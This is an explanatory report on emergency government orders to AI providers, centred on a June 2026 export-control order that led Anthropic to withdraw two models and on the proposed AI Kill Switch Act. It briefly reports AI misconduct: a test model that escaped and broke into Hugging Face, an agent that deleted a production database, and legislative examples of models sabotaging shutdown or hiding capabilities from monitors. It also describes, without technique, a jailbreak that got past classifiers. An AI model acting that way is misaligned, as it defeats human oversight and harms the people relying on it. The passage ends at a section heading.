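# Emergency government orders to AI providers: deadlines, preservation of evidence and later verification

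## What an emergency order asks of an AI provider

An emergency order is a binding instruction from a government that takes effect at once, with any hearing or appeal coming afterwards. Regulators have long issued such orders to airlines, mine operators and the owners of computer networks, but only recently to AI providers, the companies that run AI models and give others access to them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law against the developer Anthropic, which withdrew two models worldwide within hours, as the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill pending in committee in the U.S. Congress, would create a dedicated power to issue such orders. Despite the name, there is no physical switch for an official to press. The company itself would have to disable or slow a number of technical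 processes, as the German broadcaster DW explained in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), so the government depends on its cooperation.

Suppose that at 5 p.m. an agency orders a provider to stop a model by 7 p.m. The two hours between receiving the order and the deadline for carrying it out are the compliance window. In that time engineers have to find every place where the model runs, and someone has to decide whether the order also covers use by the provider's own staff. The provider needs to warn hospitals and banks that have built software on the model. Nobody may delete the records that would later show whether the agency was right. At 7 p.m. the provider reports that it has finished, and the agency has to decide whether to believe the report.

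### How a provider serves a model

Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model to produce outputs, a process called inference. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on machines that it or a partner controls. Customers send requests over the internet through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another, and they receive the outputs but not the weights.

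A request first reaches a gateway, where software checks the customer's credentials and passes the request to machines with spare capacity. A large service has many gateways. *SkyWalker* (2025), a design for distributing this traffic, places at least one in every region, because a single central gateway would slow requests down and could disable the whole service if it failed.

Many copies of the weights sit behind the gateways. Anthropic described its arrangement in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, after bugs degraded its Claude models in late summer 2025. It served Claude through its own API and two partner clouds, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three families of chips, and spread each model across tens of chips or more. A repair for one bug, first deployed on September 4, had reached Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by September 16, but the rollout on Bedrock was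 still incomplete when Anthropic published its account. A shutdown need not take twelve days, because refusing access takes far less testing than repairing a fault. But partner clouds change on their own schedules, and closing the provider's gateway does not cut off access through them. In June 2026 Anthropic had to ask Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

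The regions matter because some services send a request to whichever region has capacity. *HACO* (2026), a paper on the reliability of such systems, describes how Bedrock's global setting can route a request to any of Amazon's commercial regions worldwide, and how an access log shows which region handled it. That log is part of telemetry, the records a running system produces: requests, outputs, tool calls, errors, access logs and machine load.

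A provider's staff also use its models for testing and research, sometimes by routes that bypass the customer gateway, and a model still in testing may have no customers at all. In July 2026, DW reported, a pre-release OpenAI model escaped its test environment, reached the internet and broke into the startup Hugging Face. An order that cut off only customers would have left that model running.

### What each action changes

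The verbs in an order therefore refer to changes at different points of this machinery.

| Action | What changes | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The gateway admits fewer requests per hour, or the provider assigns fewer chips to the model | All uses, at a lower rate |
| Suspend an account | The gateway rejects one customer's credentials | Every other account |
| Cut off users | The provider's gateways and its partner clouds reject all customers | Staff use, tests and internal jobs |
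| Stop inference | The programs that compute outputs end on every machine | Nothing runs, but the weights stay in storage and staff can reload them |
| Shut down | Anything from withdrawal from sale to destruction of the weights | Depends on the meaning chosen |

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for handling dangerous models already in use, distinguishes several actions that people call shutdown. A developer can pull a model from the market, disconnect power to the part of the data centre that hosts it, or decommission it, which can mean deleting data or physically destroying equipment. The developer can also bar the model from returning to service until an independent review approves it. If an agency's order says only "shut down", the company must choose among these actions, and decommissioning may destroy the evidence.

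"Suspend" is nearly as vague, since it can refer to one account or the whole model. Some tools offer more specific options. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent (a program in which a model carries out tasks by itself) or a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs, which is useful because a script the agent has already launched elsewhere can keep running after the model stops.

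A provider can also exempt particular customers. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company limits prompts per hour for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. In another, the company rejects the same exemption because attackers could hack into the approved accounts. Whether a narrow order is safer than a broad one depends on how well the provider knows who is sending the requests.

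### Why nobody can recall public weights

The discussion so far assumes that only the provider and its partners hold copies of the model. Developers of open-weight models, however, publish the weights for anyone to download. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit rates, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue a model, but the developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever downloads the model can remove its safety mechanisms and share the modified version without the developer's knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

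An order to the developer of an open-weight model could shut down the developer's own hosted service and official download page, but it would not stop copies on other people's machines. Identifying marks in the weights or outputs can help investigators trace a copy to its source, though *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these marks as hard to maintain once the weights are public. Tracing a copy also does not stop it from running. A stolen copy of a hosted model raises the same difficulty.

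This also limits what an agency can gain by stopping a hosted model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimated in February that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. If the agency is worried about a capability, such as finding software flaws, an open model that the agency cannot stop may match it within about a year. The order remains just as useful if the agency is worried about the conduct of one particular system, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

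### Neighbouring instruments

A regulation applies to every company of a described kind, and in the United States an agency normally publishes a draft and collects comments before it takes effect. An emergency order usually addresses one company or a few, without that step. The Commerce Department can also act on a single company through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs an export licence for a named item or activity. Rozenshtein explains that the letter avoids the delay of public rulemaking. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations, released in November 2026 and not yet law, that combine standing baseline standards for all AI companies with authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

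A voluntary request has no legal force, but it often comes first. The US administration says that officials asked Anthropic to fix a flaw or withdraw the model before the June order, and that the company refused. The Californian power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone awry, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). Under that power, a company's refusal of a request would help justify an order.

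An agency issues an emergency order on its own, and a court reviews the order only if someone challenges it. An injunction is issued by a judge after the party requesting it has argued for it, and the company usually gets to answer first. Courts can also grant short temporary orders without hearing the other side. These are closer to emergency orders, but a judge has still looked at the evidence.

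A provider's terms of service may let it suspend a customer who breaks the rules, but they do not give an agency power to command the provider, because a contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. The terms do make it easier for the provider to comply with an order. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to state in their customer contracts that they may impose restrictions and shutdowns, so that customers have fair warning that their software might stop working.

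### The eight parts of an order

Emergency powers are described in different terms in different industries, but eight parts are enough to describe and compare them. Several of these parts remain unsettled for AI. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that it is unclear who may use such a power, what stops as a result, and when that is justified.

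- Trigger: the event or finding that permits an order, and the official entitled to make that finding. Without a defined trigger a provider cannot know in advance what would expose it to an order, and a court has little against which to judge one.
- Action ordered: the specific change the provider must make, and to which systems. If an order gives only a goal, such as making a model safe, the company may choose the reading that suits it, or switch off far more than the danger requires.
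- Compliance window: two hours in the example above. Without a fixed time, company and agency can argue afterwards about whether a slow response was a violation. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* a provider would have to preserve data, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable", with no number of hours.
- Preservation: a duty not to delete or alter specified data, such as weights and telemetry. It need not include handing the data over. Without it, routine deletion continues and investigators may find nothing left to examine.
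- Notice to users: a message to the people and companies that depend on the model, telling them what will stop and when. Otherwise a hospital learns of the order from an error message, with no time to switch to a backup.
- Confirmation: the company's own statement that it has carried out the order. Without one, the agency cannot tell a finished shutdown from a half-finished one, and has no statement to hold the company to if a copy turns up later.
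- Verification: a check of that statement by someone else, using evidence that the company's word does not settle. A customer can see that the public gateway refuses requests. Staff use, or a forgotten copy on a partner's cloud, is invisible from outside, so without verification the agency is trusting the company on exactly the points that matter most.
- Review: reconsideration by the agency or an appeal to a court, which may include a stay, a suspension of the order during the challenge. Without review a mistaken order can stand indefinitely, and the agency may never have to show its grounds.

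### Speed against evidence

An agency issues an emergency order because waiting seems dangerous, so it is likely to act before the facts are in. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the June letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around one model's safeguards. The administration considered the flaw grave. Neither side could settle the disagreement before the order took effect. Acting wrongly and waiting too long can both do harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that automated systems can fail rapidly, but also that an abrupt shutdown can break the applications built on a model and, in certain industries, lead to loss of life. When the evidence is weak, throttling or suspending a few accounts can allow time to check it, provided that one more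 request could not do the damage.

A hurried shutdown can also destroy the evidence needed to resolve the dispute. Cutting the power erases the chips' working memory, including the state of tasks in progress. An engineer who wipes a server so that nobody can restart the model may erase the logs too. Records can expire even if nobody deletes them. To investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards, Anthropic had set a 30-day retention period for customer data from Fable 5, one of the two models it withdrew. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would give a company 60 days to file for court review, so without a duty to preserve evidence, data kept for only 30 days would be gone before some challenges began.

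A provider can remove part of the conflict by closing the gateways first, then copying the logs and the contents of memory, and cutting the power last. This works well when the danger comes from outside users, but less well when the model itself is interfering with its monitoring, because the model may keep acting and altering records while engineers copy them.

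## The US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations doing defensive security work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Three days later, a letter from the Commerce Department led the company to withdraw both. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, the department lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial model already in wide public use, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

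### From launch to shutdown

Officials knew Fable 5 was about to launch. POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the administration and Britain's AI Security Institute had both reviewed the model. An executive order of June 2 had asked developers to offer new models for this kind of review. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, notes that the order gave the government no formal role in approving releases.

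On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards by wording requests in a particular way. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic eavesdropping and government cybersecurity, to help review the problem. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the NSA answered that users could strip away Fable 5's guardrails.

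The main events of Friday, June 12, fell within about ten hours.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | POLITICO |
| 1 p.m. or 1:15 p.m. | Officials tell Anthropic by phone to take the models down within 90 minutes | Axios; The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
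| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

### The compliance window

Accounts differ on when the 90 minutes began. The law firm Spencer Fane counts them from the letter in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), but the two reports that give clock times count them from the phone call some four hours earlier. The call is much the likelier starting point, because a 90-minute allowance fits neither the letter's terms nor Anthropic's later description of the order. The letter applied "until further notice" and required a licence before any further export, according to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately.

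The figure comes from unnamed people, mostly on the company's side. Axios attributes it to an Anthropic source, POLITICO to a person close to the company and Nolan to a source familiar with it, and these may all be the same person. The Times report cites people briefed on the discussions. A White House official told POLITICO that the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. The person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that officials had simply declared a deadline. There could have been both hours of calls and a short deadline, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the company had a choice.

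If officials set that deadline, it expired by 2:45 p.m. with both models still running. It had no legal force because the department had not yet issued an order. The binding letter that followed allowed no time to comply, and Anthropic took about four and a half hours to cut off public access.

### The action ordered

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. It did not order the company to shut anything down. Because export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

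Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it shut everyone out because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address may suggest where a customer lives, but neither establishes citizenship. A business account can also have thousands of users whom only their employer knows. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

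Lutnick seems to have intended a full shutdown. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned him that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal. The order's wording was narrower than that goal, and it led to a full shutdown only because Anthropic had no nationality checks ready. A provider that had already verified its users' citizenship could have complied with the same letter and kept its models running for Americans.

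### Legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for "dual-use" exports, meaning civilian goods and technology with military uses. The department has sent is-informed letters under this law fairly regularly for semiconductors and chip-making equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters concerned dealings with specific parties, and public restrictions often followed, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals.

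The order cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, in the export regulations, allows the department to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick's letter named that risk, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

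Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis, but it finds the legal theory new. A January 2025 rule covered model weights, whereas the letter treated the model itself as the controlled item. The letter also treated API access as an export, although the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The letter also applied to all countries, while the military intelligence rule applies to particular ones.

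Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. Four members of Congress from both parties had already questioned this reasoning in a letter of June 18, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They pointed to a passage in the 2018 Act that they read as requiring interagency consultation and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's answer covers the power to send is-informed letters but does not obviously cover the emerging-technology power, so whether the department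 could lawfully skip the review may depend on which power supported the order.

### Review

A company that doubted the order could not safely disobey it. "Failure to comply will result in prompt criminal and civil penalties," Lutnick wrote, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Challenging the order in court is also harder than usual, because the 2018 Act exempts export control functions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

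A customer made the first of these arguments. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a startup that had built its litigation software on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. The company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department withdrew the controls a week later, leaving the court little to overturn.

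The letter explained how to apply to the department for a licence, but the requirement had no end date. The four members of Congress asked what criteria the department would use to rescind the requirement, how long that would take and who would decide. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill that followed, would at least explicitly allow companies to go to court.

### The trigger and the evidence for it

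Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look harmful. The company deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests too. It calls this extra zone a safety margin, because a user who gets past the classifiers will often reach only harmless material. It therefore distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get no further than the margin, from narrow ones, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them.

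Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic considers this a minor jailbreak. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Several officials told the Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's best model had the same capabilities.

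White House officials thought Anthropic was not taking the problem seriously. The company had held back an earlier Mythos model in April, saying it could wreak havoc in the wrong hands, and Amodei had compared the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb. Now he was defending a public version with a known weakness in its safeguards. An administration official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that it probably could not make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

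Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have extracted from the more capable model that worried the government. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The department did not publish its own analysis, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. But the Times, citing people briefed on the discussions, reported that the department's own testing of Fable 5 before the launch had revealed no significant concerns.

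Officials also gave several reasons for the order, and each implied a different way to end it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak, after which Fable 5 could return. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official said that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though it could not establish on what evidence. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. The letter did not settle which of these concerns Anthropic had to resolve to get its model back.

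Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic in public. On June 14 a group of them sent Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, an open letter asking them to lift the restrictions. Reuters reported more than 80 signatories, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported more than 100, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from the people who find and fix software flaws, and that no real risk justified it.

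### Suspicions of a political motive

The order followed months of conflict over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Just Security noted that the Commerce Department had not explained why it singled out Anthropic's models, which had led some to suspect deliberate targeting. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was legal warfare against Anthropic or extreme national security hawkishness. He found it strange that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would deny the best American models to Britain.

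Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Some evidence supports them. Officials said that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the government before release. Later in June they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). But that was a request made before launch, while Anthropic's order came after launch and carried criminal penalties. Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the order. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

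None of this establishes a motive. Published criteria would have let outsiders check whether OpenAI's or Google's models met them too. The members of Congress asked for that comparison, including with open-weight models that remained in public use.

### Preservation and notice to users

The department did not publish the letter at the time, but Bloomberg, Reuters and the Times saw copies. Their reports describe the licence requirement, the application procedure and the penalties. None mentions an obligation to preserve weights, logs or anything else, though the letter may have contained one in a passage they did not report.

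Anthropic was keeping some of the evidence under its 30-day retention rule. The rule covers users' prompts and the outputs of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, both on Anthropic's own services and on partner clouds. It took effect on the day of the launch, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic says it keeps the data because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The rule mainly affected business customers who had previously arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep them, according to its *Covered Models*.

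The 30-day retention period was just long enough in June. Prompts from launch day would have reached the limit on July 9, nine days after the department lifted its controls. If the talks had continued into mid-July, the earliest records would have begun to be deleted unless one of the exceptions applied. The rule also covers only prompts and outputs, so it would not by itself preserve the version of the classifier that Amazon's researchers had bypassed, which an investigator would need to repeat their test.

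The company has since loosened the rule. At the end of August it announced new safeguards for business customers, which it says protect privacy as well as storing no data would, while still letting it police misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, and in the meantime some eligible customers can use the Fable models with no data retention. After a future order, an agency might therefore have to ask many separate customers for the records, and some of those records would never have existed.

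Anthropic gave users little notice. It announced the shutdown late on Friday evening in a blog post and on X, apologised for the disruption and said its other models would keep working. The reports do not mention a warning before access ended, or whether the order required one. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was shut down. Customers could switch to an older Claude model, which probably made the interruption less dangerous than a complete outage. But a business that had built its product around Fable 5, as Legion had, could not be sure an older model would be good enough.

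### Confirmation and verification

In its public statement that Friday, Anthropic wrote that it was complying and was "removing access" for all users, which described work in progress. The published accounts do not show whether the company later told the department that it had finished, or whether the letter required it to.

Those accounts also do not describe anyone checking the shutdown. Customers could tell that Fable 5 had stopped responding, but they could not tell whether a foreign employee at Anthropic still had access, which the letter also prohibited. Amazon had reported the jailbreak and also ran one of the clouds through which Anthropic sold the models. It could have confirmed that access through its own service had ended, but it could not see Anthropic's other systems.

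The models almost certainly kept running somewhere, because Anthropic's engineers and government researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards over the next two weeks, which is hard to do without running the model. This did not breach the letter as reported, which restricted who could receive the models but did not require Anthropic to stop inference. An inspector therefore could not have verified compliance by looking for idle chips, and would have needed a list of everyone who used the models after June 12, with evidence of each person's nationality. Anthropic had said that it lacked such evidence for its customers.

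### How the department lifted the controls

Technical talks began at once, and Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day, at first by video. On June 15, senior technical staff went to the Commerce Department. A US official told Axios that the company initially wanted to show it had already resolved the problem. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, and the company made more. The heads of the agencies involved then gave their approval one after another.

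The main result was a new classifier trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure does not measure how well it would handle other techniques. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This seems hard to reconcile with the official's account of rejected fixes, though safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one known technique.

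The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under the controls. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In the letter he mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but gave no details.

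Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that four days later Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. The same day, Anthropic publicly committed to giving the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, reporting significant jailbreaks quickly, and supplying staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. Anthropic presented the commitments as its own and did not say whether the department had made any of them a condition of lifting the controls.

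It also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. With this scale, both sides could at least have argued about the same four questions on June 12. But the standard would be voluntary, and the government can still compel companies to act. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

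## The AI Kill Switch Act and the other bills before Congress

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. Congress on July 23, 2026, about six weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) calls the export law used in June "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies".

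The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to require the largest AI companies to keep, at all times, the technical means to stop their models. After certain incidents, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to use those means. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The text that Lieu's office posted is dated July 13, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same thresholds and penalties for the version he introduced ten days later. Press accounts often differ from that text, sometimes on points that would decide whether an order was lawful.

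### Which companies and models the bill covers

A model is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices, as determined by the secretary. If those prices fell, a developer could use more computing power before exceeding the threshold.

A company is a "covered entity" if it operates covered technology, or a system that incorporates it, and offers the technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, points out in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the bill, unlike most state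 safety laws, covers companies that build systems on someone else's model. She expects few companies to meet the revenue condition.

If "such technology" means the particular model, that condition would exempt every new model until at least the end of its release year. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025, and on this reading Anthropic would not have been a covered entity for it at any time in 2026. A court might instead add up the revenue from all of a company's covered models. CISA could also settle the question, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

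Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), but the text does not exempt them by name. A company that earned enough from hosting an open-weight model would be covered for its hosted service, though it could do nothing about downloaded copies. When CISA updates the definitions, it must also consider how a company makes its weights available, so it might later try to cover more open-weight developers.

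### What counts as an incident

The secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
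- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of lost control include a model that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Unlike the bill's second kind of incident, a loss of control doesn't have to cause any actual damage. Lieu mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April because it had decided to fix a mismatch in login credentials. If a covered model had powered that agent, the deletion could arguably have counted as a loss of control, however little damage it did.

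Under the AI Kill Switch Act, something must already have happened before the government can issue an order. A test result showing that a model could help someone build a weapon would not be enough. Many summaries, however, describe a power to act on danger alone. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, Reuters, 2026) says officials could shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. Lieu's article refers to a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", and *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill does use the word "risk", but in the provisions on what a company must be able to do, such as suspending an account that poses a risk of an incident.

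Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would also determine which security incidents the bill covers. However, the bill's text lets the agency update the definitions for companies and technology but not for incidents. A future administration could therefore use rulemaking to subject more companies to orders, but not to add new grounds for issuing them.

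### The standing shutdown capability

Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The sponsors say that companies would also have to be able to throttle a model, but the bill lists throttling only among the measures that CISA must consider requiring. Those measures also include disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. If CISA decided against them, a company could comply with little more than an off switch and a way to block accounts, which would leave few options for the graduated response that Lieu promises.

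CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, so they could arrive three months after the binding rule. The power to issue emergency orders has no waiting period, so a company could receive an order before any rule required it to have the means to obey.

Companies would have to report an incident to the secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it. They could report sooner, and an official could learn of an incident some other way, but a company could lawfully wait the full 15 days, and the model could keep running in the meantime.

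### The order and its three duties

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* says those two officials could also order a shutdown, but the bill's text gives them only an advisory role. The action ordered must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may include any of the four actions that companies must be able to carry out, and the wording also allows milder ones.

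The company must then, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify operators and users, and confirm to the secretary that it has carried out the order. The bill sets no deadline in hours for these duties, and no time at all for the shutdown itself. The secretary could set a deadline in each order, since nothing in the text forbids it. Without one, a company could argue that six days was as fast as practicable for a model running on several partner clouds. The dispute would also affect the fine, because officials could not count the days of violation until they had decided when the violation began.

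The bill would not require anyone to preserve records until the secretary issues an order. Suppose a company discovers an incident on March 1 and reports it on March 16, and the secretary issues an order on April 2. If the company deletes prompts and outputs after 30 days, the records from March 1 will already be gone. A preservation duty that began when the company discovered the incident would cover those records.

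The text does not define telemetry, which could mean the content of every conversation or only access logs and machine load. A safety classifier that failed during the incident is not part of the main model's weights and may not count as telemetry either, so the duty to preserve may not cover it. The duty has no end date, so a company might have to store an enormous volume of customers' data indefinitely. The duty does make clear that "shut down" is not an instruction to destroy the weights, since the company must preserve them.

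The notice must tell each operator or user about the order and how it might affect them, but only "to the extent practicable". The bill does not require the notice to come before the model stops. The company would not have to swear to its confirmation, list the systems it had stopped or say when it had stopped them.

### Audit and the report to Congress

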